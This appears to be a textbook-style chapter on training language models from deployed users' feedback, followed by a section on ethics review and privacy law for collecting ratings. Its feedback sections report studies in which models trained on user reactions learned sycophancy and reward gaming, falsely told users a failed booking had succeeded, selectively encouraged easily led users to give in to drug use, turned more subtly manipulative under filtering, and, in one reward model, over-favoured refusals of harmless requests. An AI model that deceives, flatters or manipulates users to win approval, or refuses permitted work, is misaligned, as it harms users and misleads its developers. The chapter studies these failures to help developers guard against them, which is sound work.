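Expert ratings are slow to collect, while users of a deployed system react to its answers every day. Explicit feedback is a deliberate reaction to an answer, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is what a developer infers from behaviour, such as a user rephrasing a question. Users know what they wanted, while hired raters have to guess. But users react only when they feel like it, follow no rubric and often can't check whether an answer is correct.

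### What a deployed system can record

Some signals provide far more feedback than others. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in 1,000. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a tool in the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and programmers accept or reject every suggestion it shows.

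| Signal | Volume and delay | What it can mean | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Low; seconds | The user liked or disliked the answer, for any reason | 1 or 0 for one answer |
| Side-by-side choice | As many as the developer asks for; seconds | One answer looked better than the other | A comparison |
| Heart or other emoji | Very low; seconds | Approval, thanks or a goodbye | 1 for a heart, 0 for none |
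| Rewording of the request | Moderate; the next message | The answer missed the point, or the request was unclear | A low level of satisfaction |
| Correction | Moderate; the next message | The answer has a fault, or the user has a personal preference | A low level of satisfaction, or a revised answer to pair with the original |
| Accepting or keeping a suggestion | Very high in a code editor; seconds to days | The suggestion was good enough to use | 1 or 0 for one suggestion |
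| Return visit | One per user; days or weeks | Satisfaction, habit or dependence | One label for a whole set of conversations |

Side-by-side choices fit the Bradley-Terry loss directly. For thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the developer can train the reward model to predict p, the probability that a rating is positive. The loss is −log p after a thumbs-up and −log(1 − p) after a thumbs-down. Hearts have no negative counterpart, so the developer has to treat a missing heart as a negative label, even though most users who didn't leave one may have been satisfied.

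Han and colleagues measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They took a public dataset of comparisons, randomly kept one answer from each pair and labelled it 1 or 0 according to whether the annotator had chosen it. The resulting model was about 3% less accurate at picking the better answer than one trained on pairs, and the gap was marginal with more than 100,000 examples. This suggests that the missing second answer is a minor problem, but the annotators had judged every pair, so the test doesn't show what happens when users choose which answers to react to.

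Return visits are the hardest signal to turn into labels. If someone reads 20 answers and comes back a week later, the developer has one label for all 20 and can't tell which of them led the person to return. Return visits work better for comparing two versions of a system across large groups of users.

### The heart-reaction study

Han and colleagues looked for a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive and linked to long-term satisfaction. They measured whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

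These links are weaker than they sound. If 40% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 42%. A 10-point increase in the heart rate is also a hundred times the average rate. And people who already like the chatbot may both send more hearts and come back more often, in which case getting more hearts would not make anyone stay.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether an answer would get a heart, based on up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message and the answer. The training data had 1 million examples, including 100,000 with hearts. Collecting that many hearts takes about 100 million messages at a rate of one heart per 1,000 messages. Hearts were much more common in the training data than in real use, so the model's probabilities were too high for ordinary traffic, but this has little effect on how it ranks answers.

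On later conversations, the model scored a randomly chosen message with a heart higher than one without a heart 85% of the time. Across ten new versions of the chatbot, the average score for replies to 10,000 fixed prompts also predicted the change in how often real users gave hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. But the model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues judged it useful mainly for improving tone.

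They combined it with two reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts. For every prompt, the policy generated four answers and trained on the one with the highest score, under a KL penalty.

For the live test, Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of the three resulting policies and collected at least 1 million prompts for each.

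| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise in hearts at the higher weight is well supported, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 37%. The 9.7% rise at the lower weight is much less certain, with an interval of about 1% to 19%. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many. If this grouping by user increased the variance by more than about 17%, the 9.7% rise would no longer be statistically significant.

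Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a Bradley-Terry reward mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. The differences are easier to interpret. If the helpfulness model is well calibrated, a drop of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the original policy's answer roughly 56% of the time, and a drop of 0.07 means they would prefer it about 52% of the time.

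The heart-trained policies also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often send a heart when a conversation ends well. Both policies asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example, the policy with the lower weight answered a greeting with a farewell. The one with the higher weight sometimes repeated its goodbyes turn after turn when the user typed something unclear. Overall, answers became more cheerful but not longer, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

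This is overoptimization that anyone can spot by reading a few conversations. A reward for agreeing with users would be harder to notice, because each answer could look reasonable by itself.

### Learning from follow-up messages

A follow-up message often contains more information than a reaction, since it may explain what was wrong. The share of follow-ups that contain feedback depends on how feedback is defined. *WildReward* sampled 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and classified 17% as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neither. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in about nine out of ten follow-ups. Their definition included reworded requests and requests for missing information, which a stricter classifier may treat as ordinary conversation.

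#### Training a reward model on follow-ups

*WildReward* turns these messages into labels in four steps.

1. A language model sorts each follow-up into one of five levels: rejection, correction, neutral, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. Positive engagement includes a relevant further question. When the evidence is weak, the model chooses neutral.
2. The pipeline looks for hidden approval among the neutral messages. If a user praises an answer within two turns of a neutral message on the same subject, the answer before the neutral message also gets a positive label. This adds about 12,000 positive examples.
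3. The language model checks complaints about refusals. If the policy was right to refuse a harmful request, the complaint should not count against it. This step corrects 572 labels.
4. The pipeline discards the remaining neutral messages, which leaves about 186,000 labelled answers.

The reward model then predicts how likely each answer is to exceed levels 1, 2 and 3 of the four remaining levels. The answer's score is 1 plus the sum of these three probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6.

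The 8-billion-parameter model chose the better answer in 69.7% of the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more polished style. The best of eight conventional reward models reached 62.8%. On the older RewardBench, the model scored 86.0%, well below the best conventional result of 95.1%. Feedback from real users apparently made it less likely to favor style over quality, perhaps because users complain about answers that look good but don't work.

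The researchers also used the reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model generated eight answers to each prompt, and DPO trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. Its average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when it was trained with a conventional reward model. For the same number of examples, reward models were better when the data came from ten times as many users.

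Correcting 572 labels, 0.3% of the dataset, had a surprisingly large effect. On test pairs with harmful requests, a 4-billion-parameter version of the reward model preferred the proper refusal 28.5% of the time without the corrections and 90.4% with them. But on harmless requests, the share of pairs in which it preferred a helpful answer to a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The corrections made the model favour refusals in general, so a team that copies this step should test both kinds of request.

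#### Training the policy directly

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model. Their method relies on the fact that a language model can often improve an answer once it has seen the user's complaint. For each word or word fragment in the original answer, the method calculates:

Signal = log(probability with the follow-up in view / probability without it)

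Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. If the first word after "yes" had a probability of 0.20 originally and 0.02 with the complaint in the model's context, its signal is ln(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3. Training makes that word less likely next time. Words that become more probable given the follow-up get a positive signal. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing from that message.

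The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which they selected for signs of feedback. The conversations contained about 50,000 follow-ups. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters improved on all five tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The 4-billion-parameter version gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and programming prompts. The other two models improved only slightly.

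When the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model to copy the recorded answers, its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 18.9%, so the gains did not come from imitation. When they trained the larger model on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead of selected ones, it still improved slightly on general instructions but fell from 14.0% to 13.4% on the hard prompts.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time. Adapting this quickly is also a risk, because the method cannot distinguish a reasonable request from an attempt to wear down the model's safety training. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge this and call for additional safeguards.

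### How noisy the signal is

Users sometimes praise a model for bad behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that messages leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users thank a model for answering requests it should have refused. When they trained models towards praised answers and away from criticized ones, the results were mixed. A Vicuna model trained on one set of conversations stayed at 6.09 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. A Mistral model improved slightly on both.

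They also tried having a stronger model rewrite each criticized answer to address the complaint, then training the smaller models on the rewritten answers. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench after this training, compared with 6.38 when it was trained on the stronger model's answers to the original requests, written without seeing the complaints. On WildBench, training on the rewritten answers gave the lower score, 23.4 compared with 28.0.

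Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that tests like these hide the value of feedback. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. Simulated feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. On real conversations, user feedback raised the share of complaints fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. But when only the version written with feedback fixed the user's complaint, an AI judge preferred that version in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

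The results on planted errors are stronger evidence than those on real conversations. Human checkers agreed well with the automatic verdicts on whether a planted error was gone (kappa 0.81), but the kappa on real conversations was only 0.24. The measure used for real conversations also favours the feedback, because it is based on whether the new answer addresses a complaint that only one of the two versions had access to.

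Even sound feedback may apply to only one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks for one may not want it vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated that only 47.9% of the criticism they collected should change the answer for everyone. A complaint can therefore be very useful for fixing the answer it refers to but a poor label for training a general reward model.

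Politeness causes a different kind of error. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small customer-service agents every night on the conversations that simulated customers seemed happy with. The customers couldn't see the booking database, so they often thanked the agent after it made the wrong change or none. About 80% of the conversations chosen for training were failures. Agents with 1.7 billion parameters completed 23% of test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. Similar agents that learned only from confirmed successes also declined, to 13%, apparently because most of those successes came from one type of task.

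In Kongsilp's shopping experiments, the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right, but warm thanks could still be mistaken for approval. Three of five agents stopped buying anything after learning from one to three polite farewells by customers who had given up. A better method of interpreting reactions, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, reduced the share of such messages misread as approval from 15.8% to 1.0%. This method can't correct feedback from customers who are sincerely mistaken about whether the purchase was right.

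### When reactions favour the wrong answer

Suppose a medical chatbot gives two kinds of answer to people who want antibiotics for a cold. The correct answer tells them that antibiotics won't help, and the agreeable one tells them to ask for a prescription. Out of every 10,000 users who see each answer, the reactions are:

| Answer | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | No reaction | Positive share of reactions |
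|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but unwelcome | 100 (1%) | 300 (3%) | 9,600 | 25% |
| Agreeable but wrong | 300 (3%) | 100 (1%) | 9,600 | 75% |

A reward model trained only on these reactions learns to predict a 75% chance of a positive reaction for the wrong answer and 25% for the correct one. With 400 reactions to each answer, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. With a hundred times as many users, it falls to about 0.4 points. The estimates are then more precise, but the reward model still scores the wrong answer higher.

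Counting silence as a 0 doesn't solve the problem either. The wrong answer would then have a 3% chance of a thumbs-up and the correct one 1%, so the wrong answer would still rank higher. The reactions come from 4% of users, and the other 96% might have judged the answers quite differently.

Studies suggest that people do have biases of this kind. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants in two studies rated sycophantic answers, which tell people what they want to hear, 9% higher in quality than other answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations in which an AI model risked weakening users' judgement or control over their lives, and found that these conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Both results show that approval can rise along with behaviour a developer would want to avoid, though neither shows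 that users prefer harm.

#### What lay raters miss

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether ordinary people notice when a supportive answer takes the user's side too readily. They gave GPT-5.6 posts from Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice, and had it reply in its default style, as a friend, and as a therapist. The share of answers that agreed with the writer's interpretation of events was 13 percentage points higher when the model replied as a friend than when it replied as a therapist. Two clinically trained raters and 94 members of the public then judged a sample of the answers.

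When both experts found that an answer endorsed the user's view of events or moral judgement, or amplified the user's emotion, a majority of lay raters noticed in only 18 of 30 cases (60%). When both experts found no such behaviour, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. Lay raters also rated the three styles almost equally helpful, between 2.73 and 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4. A team that chose a style by these ratings would have no reason to avoid the one that endorsed users most.

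Adding lay raters would improve reliability only slowly. A single lay rater's reliability on endorsement was 0.08, which gives 0.21 for the average of three raters and 0.44 for the average of nine. The experts themselves agreed only moderately on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing. Endorsement is also sometimes right, for example when someone really has been treated unfairly.

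The study's lay raters read strangers' problems, so its results may not hold for users reacting to answers about their own. Someone who is upset may be even less likely to notice that an answer is too agreeable, but Chi and colleagues did not test this.

### Early experiments on targeting users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could teach a model to deceive and manipulate users. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on simulated users' reactions. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users gave poor feedback when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

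In another setting, simulated users described temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to give in. Background information hinted at whether each user was independent or easily led. Even when only 2% of users were easily led, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

Targeting increases the model's total reward because it doesn't reduce the reward from the other 98% of users. It is also hard to detect. If the behaviour affects 2% of users and a team reads 100 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 13% chance that none of them contains it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration after training.

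Williams and colleagues tried mixing in ordinary safety training and using AI judges to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Both helped in some settings, but the filters sometimes led the model to manipulate users more subtly. The simulated users reacted more predictably than real people would, and the hints about their character were unusually clear. The experiments therefore show that a model trained this way can learn to target certain users, but they don't establish how often this happens in real products.

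### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

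The antibiotics example shows how this can happen. On the log-odds scale, the reaction model scores the wrong answer ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.1, and the correct one −1.1, a difference of 2.2 points. Suppose the primary reward puts the correct answer 1.5 points ahead and the reaction score has a weight of 0.5. The correct answer still wins by 1.5 − 0.5 × 2.2 = 0.4 points. If other changes then halve the primary reward's contribution to 0.75 points, the correct answer loses by 0.35 points, even though the weight on reactions is still 0.5.

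Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's offline tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the good test results and the testers' impressions, and it decided to go ahead with the launch.

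The A/B test was not a fully independent check, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which partly overlap with what the new reward had trained the model to improve. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will score well on both the reward and the test.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

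OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The case is good evidence that user reactions can hide sycophancy from a developer, but weaker evidence of how much the thumbs reward contributed to it.

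### Safeguards and the evidence for them

#### Limiting the signal's weight

The heart study gives the most direct evidence for a low weight. Cutting the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced the loss of helpfulness from 0.25 points to 0.07 and stopped the repeated goodbyes. Some bias remained, since the share of messages containing "bye" was still nearly three times the original. Safety violations were about as common as with the higher weight.

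A limit also works only if another reward scores the wrong answer lower. In the antibiotics example, the correct answer gets the higher total as long as the weight on reactions is below 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68. If annotators had missed the mistake and the primary reward scored both answers equally, any positive weight would put the wrong one ahead. A team should therefore recheck the balance whenever it changes any part of the reward. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when an answer is already helpful enough. This should prevent needless goodbyes, but they did not test it.

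#### Asking a random sample of users

The system can pick users at random from those who have agreed to take part and ask them to rate an answer, instead of waiting for reactions. Suppose that 70% of the silent 96% in the example would call the correct answer good and 50% would call the wrong one good. Across all users, the correct answer then gets 68% approval and the wrong one 51%, which reverses the ranking. About 200 ratings of each answer would be enough to detect the difference.

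The benefit depends on people replying. If only annoyed or delighted users respond, the original bias returns, so the team should track the response rate and compare users who reply with those who don't. Han and colleagues made their policies comparable by assigning users to them at random, but users still decided whether to send a heart.

Random sampling also can't correct a mistake that most users share. The experiments on sycophantic answers collected ratings by asking participants instead of waiting for volunteers to react, and agreeable answers still scored higher.

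#### Waiting for outcomes

A later outcome can show whether an answer worked once the user's first reaction has passed. In a post on training its coding agent on live use, Cursor reports that the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% in an A/B test, while dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Whether users keep an edit is better evidence of its quality than whether they thank the agent, though programmers also leave bad code in place. Cursor needed large batches of data because the signal was noisy, and it warns that models learn to exploit such rewards too.

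In Kongsilp's customer-service experiment, 1.7-billion-parameter agents that learned from confirmed results ended at 35% on airline tasks, while those that learned from customers' reactions ended at 2%. Each group had only three agents, and real systems seldom have such a complete record of what happened. Kongsilp suggests using returned goods and cancelled bookings as delayed evidence, but this still needs testing.

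Return visits are a less reliable outcome. People may come back to a chatbot because it solved their problem or because it always agrees with them. Han and colleagues also found that retention and similar long-term signals can be much harder to predict from individual answers than heart reactions are.

#### Expert audits

Experts can look for faults that users don't notice or don't mind. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that its measurements did not show, and Chi and colleagues' trained raters found endorsement that most lay raters overlooked. Both groups were imperfect, so an audit needs specific questions and more than one expert to review each difficult answer.

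An audit also has to be large enough to catch uncommon behaviours. A team needs a random sample of about 150 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that affects 2% of them. If the reviewers recognize only 60% of cases, as the lay raters did with endorsement, the team needs about 250 conversations for the same chance of spotting one. It also makes sense to add a second sample of the answers that the reaction model scores highest, because training will produce more answers like those.

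AI judges can extend an audit once experts have checked them. In Chi and colleagues' study, the two judges agreed with the experts' average on endorsement, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65. Using the same judges to filter the training data as well is risky, because similar filters in Williams and colleagues' experiments sometimes pushed the model towards manipulation that was harder to see.

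## Ethics review and access to real users

A team may need an ethics committee's approval before it collects ratings from experts or users. In the US, this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB). Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, note that more than 80 countries have similar processes. Review matters for the reward model as well as for the raters, because it can limit who gives ratings, what the team records about the raters, and how soon a new round can begin.

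### When a rater counts as a human subject

The main US regulation is the Common Rule. It requires review only if the work is research and the people involved are human subjects. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the full text. In HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), research means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher does at least one of the following:

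- obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses it
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information, if the researcher knows or could readily find out whose it is

Interaction includes any communication between researcher and participant, so an online rating task qualifies. It is usually harder to decide whether the information collected is about the rater.

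The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) reports that virtually all US universities apply it to their research on people, whoever funds it. The rule usually doesn't cover research that a company funds itself, though state, local and foreign laws may still apply. The 2018 definitions were still current in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

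#### Data about a person and data from a person

*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) argues that most people who label training data are not human subjects. For example, a worker who marks the nouns and verbs in a sentence provides information about the sentence, not about themselves.

Their argument starts from the premise that a task should have the same status whoever does it. Researchers sometimes do this kind of labelling themselves, so the researcher and the worker must be either both research staff or both subjects.

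Kaushik and colleagues give three reasons for treating both as staff. First, researchers who label sentences are not experimenting on themselves. Second, the labels are a tool for producing new knowledge, and the study does not analyse them as evidence about people. Third, if providing useful information made someone a human subject, every member of every research team would be one.

Workers become research subjects when a study analyses their behaviour. In one experiment, researchers asked some workers to write questions about a passage and paid others extra for questions that fooled a model. The researchers then compared what the two groups wrote, so the data were about the workers.

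Shmueli and colleagues find the line much less clear. Workers may reveal their political views when they label hate speech, or their mood when they label emotions. Researchers using the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk can also see how long each task took. The site gives every worker a permanent ID linked to the worker's name, email address and bank account. Shmueli and colleagues count this ID as identifiable private information, so a team that stores it needs at least an initial review. The team can avoid this by storing its own codes instead, as long as nobody can trace them back to the IDs.

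University boards disagree too. Whittier College's guidance says interviews about things or products, such as cafeteria menus, may fall outside the definition. Loyola University's guidance covers any study that will be published and that surveys or interviews people. At the University of Washington, questions about what people think usually count as information about them, while purely factual questions do not. The same request to compare two chatbot answers could therefore need review at one university and not at another.

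The symmetry argument fits some preference data better than others. If a physician checks a dose against a guideline, any qualified colleague could do the same, and the label describes the answer. But no researcher can reply for patients when a team asks them which answer they find more comforting. The reward model then learns those patients' preferences, and a paper that reports those preferences makes a claim about people.

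Keeping each rater's labels separate helps a team understand disagreement, but it also brings the work closer to research on human subjects. Jafari and colleagues interviewed their three psychiatrists and analysed how their clinical approaches differed, so those data were about the psychiatrists themselves.

#### A gap in the definition

Kaushik and colleagues also describe how a project could avoid ethics review without changing what it asks people to do. One team collects labels, replaces the workers' names with codes and releases the dataset without studying the workers. A second team analyses the workers' behaviour but never contacts or identifies them. Both teams may avoid review, although a single team doing all of this work would need it. In a similar real case, researchers used public question-answering datasets to train models that predicted which worker had written a text.

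Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the list of uses in the definition of a human subject. They also want boards to judge related studies together, so that a team can't escape review by splitting one project into two. Judging studies together would be difficult in machine learning, where researchers often think of new questions after seeing the data. A team collecting comparisons can at least tell the board about any plans to publish the dataset or study its raters.

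### How the review works

The process has up to four stages, and many rating projects stop at the first or second.

1. Determination. The team describes the project, and the institution decides whether it is research on human subjects. If it isn't, the review ends there.
2. Exemption. Some low-risk research on human subjects is exempt from most of the rule. For surveys and interviews, it is enough that the team records answers without identities, or that disclosing them could not reasonably harm people's legal position, finances, education, job prospects or reputation. Identifiable and sensitive answers can also qualify if a board checks the privacy safeguards.
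3. Expedited review. The board's chair or an experienced member reviews research that poses no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or routine tests. The study must also fit a federal list of categories. *A Framework for Navigating Institutional Review Board (IRB) Oversight* counts nine, including the collection of voice and video recordings. The reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes but cannot reject it.
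4. Full review. The board meets, and a majority of the members present must approve. A board has at least five members, including someone from outside science and someone from outside the institution.

A second exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief and harmless and involve only adults who agree in advance. The survey exemption doesn't cover surveys of children either, so a public demo that teenagers can use may need a fuller review than one for adults.

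Kaushik et al. and Shmueli et al. both stress that researchers cannot exempt their own studies from ethics review. The regulation is less explicit, since it requires a board's involvement for some exemptions but doesn't name who decides on the others. In practice, the board or an official appointed by the institution decides.

A review board considers the risks to participants, the benefits, the fairness of recruitment, consent and privacy. Under the rule, it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the results as research risks. Review therefore protects raters but not the people who later use the model, and a study that meets every requirement could still produce a reward model that trains a policy to flatter users.

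#### What the consent form has to cover

The consent form must begin with the information most likely to help someone decide whether to take part. It then covers the purpose, procedures, expected time, risks and benefits, how the team will protect confidentiality, and whom to contact. It must also make clear that people can refuse or stop without penalty. For a minimal-risk study, the board can waive the signature, so people can consent by clicking a button on an online form.

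*PaperCritic* (2026), which trained AI reviewers of scientific papers, ran three studies with expert raters. Each took about two to three hours and paid £69, £46 or £51, which is roughly £15 to £35 an hour. On the form, the team invited participants to stop and report any discomfort or unexpected emotional reaction.

If the team collects identifiable private information, the consent form must state either that the team may remove the identifiers and then reuse or share the data for later research without asking again, or that it will never do so. A team that chooses the second option cannot publish its comparison data later, even with the identifiers removed.

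When a participant withdraws, the team can easily delete their labels from the dataset, but a reward model already trained on those labels will still reflect them until the team retrains it without them. The consent form should explain this and give the date after which the team can no longer remove someone's ratings from the model.

#### How long review takes

Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) reports 81 exempt reviews, 32 expedited reviews and 9 full-board reviews completed in the third quarter of 2026. The university's review times are shorter than those at two medical schools, UT Southwestern in Dallas and the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, whose figures come from its *October December 2024 Quarterly Report*. Teams without a board can pay a commercial one. WCG's *How Long Does IRB Approval Take* advertises the shortest times, but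 WCG sells the service.

| Board | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston University, third quarter of 2026, median | 7 days | 5 days | 22 days |
| UT Southwestern, December 2023 to December 2024, range of monthly medians | 9 to 25 days | 24 to 51 days | 38 to 85 days |
| Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, last quarter of 2024, median | Not given | 63 days | 61 days |
| WCG, advertised | 1 to 3 business days | 1 to 3 business days | 5 to 8 business days |

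The median review time is a poor basis for a plan, because half of reviews take longer. At Boston University, a quarter of exempt reviews took more than 17 days, and a quarter of full reviews took more than 41. The slowest expedited review took 108 days, though the investigators may have had the application for up to 101 of them.

The choice of board can matter more than the type of review. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes an older survey in which several boards reviewed the same protocol. Approval took from 1 to 303 days, with a median of 30 days for expedited reviews and 25 for full ones. Review can be quick when a committee gives it priority. According to *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies*, the World Health Organization's committee approved studies in an average of 15 working days during an Ebola epidemic.

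#### Approving repeated rounds

Approval covers the study that the board reviewed. The team must report any change and wait for approval before making it, unless it has to act immediately to protect participants. This works for a survey with fixed questions but is a poor fit for on-policy collection, in which each round asks people to judge answers from a version of the model that did not exist when the board met.

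At the Icahn School, the median time to approve a change was 8 days for expedited review and 40 for full review. At those medians, a team that plans five rounds and needs approval before each of the last four would wait a total of 32 days with expedited review or 160 with full review. During each wait, the team either leaves the policy idle or keeps training it on comparisons that are becoming less useful.

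The remedy is to ask the board to approve a procedure for producing the answers, instead of a fixed set of answers. The protocol could include:

- the kinds of prompts the team will use and the topics it will exclude
- how training will change the policy between rounds, with the raters' instructions staying the same
- limits, such as ten rounds in a year and five hours of rating per person in each round
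- a safety check of every new policy before raters see its answers
- the events that will make the team stop and report to the board

The safety check could combine a reading of random answers with prompts that deliberately provoke rarer, more dangerous failures.

A new version of the policy then falls within the approved study. Researchers would still need an amendment to add topics such as self-harm, recruit a new group of raters, collect voice recordings or release the data. Boards may differ on which changes need an amendment, so Kaushik and colleagues advise researchers to agree on this with their own board in advance.

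A team cannot get blanket approval for plans it has not yet made. The Common Rule lets federal funders award some grants before the plans for involving people are definite, but nobody can take part until a review board has approved the actual project, unless the research is exempt or has a waiver.

### Where privacy law changes the answer

Privacy law applies separately from ethics review. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA covers insurers, hospitals and most other health care providers, along with firms that handle patient data for them. As the Congressional Research Service explains, these organizations generally need a patient's authorization to use identifiable health information for research, unless an IRB or a similar privacy board waives this requirement. Research that only reuses such information under HIPAA is exempt from the Common Rule, so that it isn't regulated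 twice.

HIPAA protection depends on who runs the assistant. The law normally applies when a patient describes chest pain to a hospital's chatbot, but usually not when the same person describes it to an independent company's general chatbot.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a project counts as research. It covers companies and universities, including those outside the EU that offer services to people there. An organization needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as consent, and a further justification for health data, such as explicit consent. Ratings stored under a code instead of a name remain personal data for a team that holds the key linking codes to people. People can withdraw their consent at any time.

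Removing account names doesn't make conversations anonymous, because people type names, workplaces and diagnoses into their prompts. The Congressional Research Service reports concerns that AI is making it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous data. It also asks whether the Common Rule protects people enough when researchers reuse private information to develop AI.

### Three collection designs

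#### Clinicians rating synthetic conversations

No patient takes part in this design, and the ratings are about the answers. If the team uses the ratings only to train or test a model, it has a good case that the clinicians are research staff. *TherapyGym* (2026), which evaluates therapy chatbots, took this position. Its two raters were licensed practitioners and coauthors, which makes that case especially strong. Hired clinicians do the same work, but a board that counts their opinions as information about them may classify them as subjects.

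The answer changes if the team studies the clinicians themselves, as Jafari and colleagues did. The study might be exempt as a survey. The exemption for benign interventions is less certain when the conversations are about suicide, because researchers must have no reason to expect participants to find the task offensive or embarrassing.

The conversations also have to be truly synthetic. If someone writes them by lightly editing patients' records, the team is using private health information and HIPAA may apply. Under the GDPR, the clinicians' names and payment details are personal data even if every patient is fictional.

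#### Patients rating a live assistant

Patients are human subjects under almost any reading of the rules, since the team interacts with them and learns about their health. The exemption for benign interventions is unlikely to apply, because wrong medical advice can do lasting harm. The team should expect expedited or full review, and HIPAA requirements if a hospital is involved.

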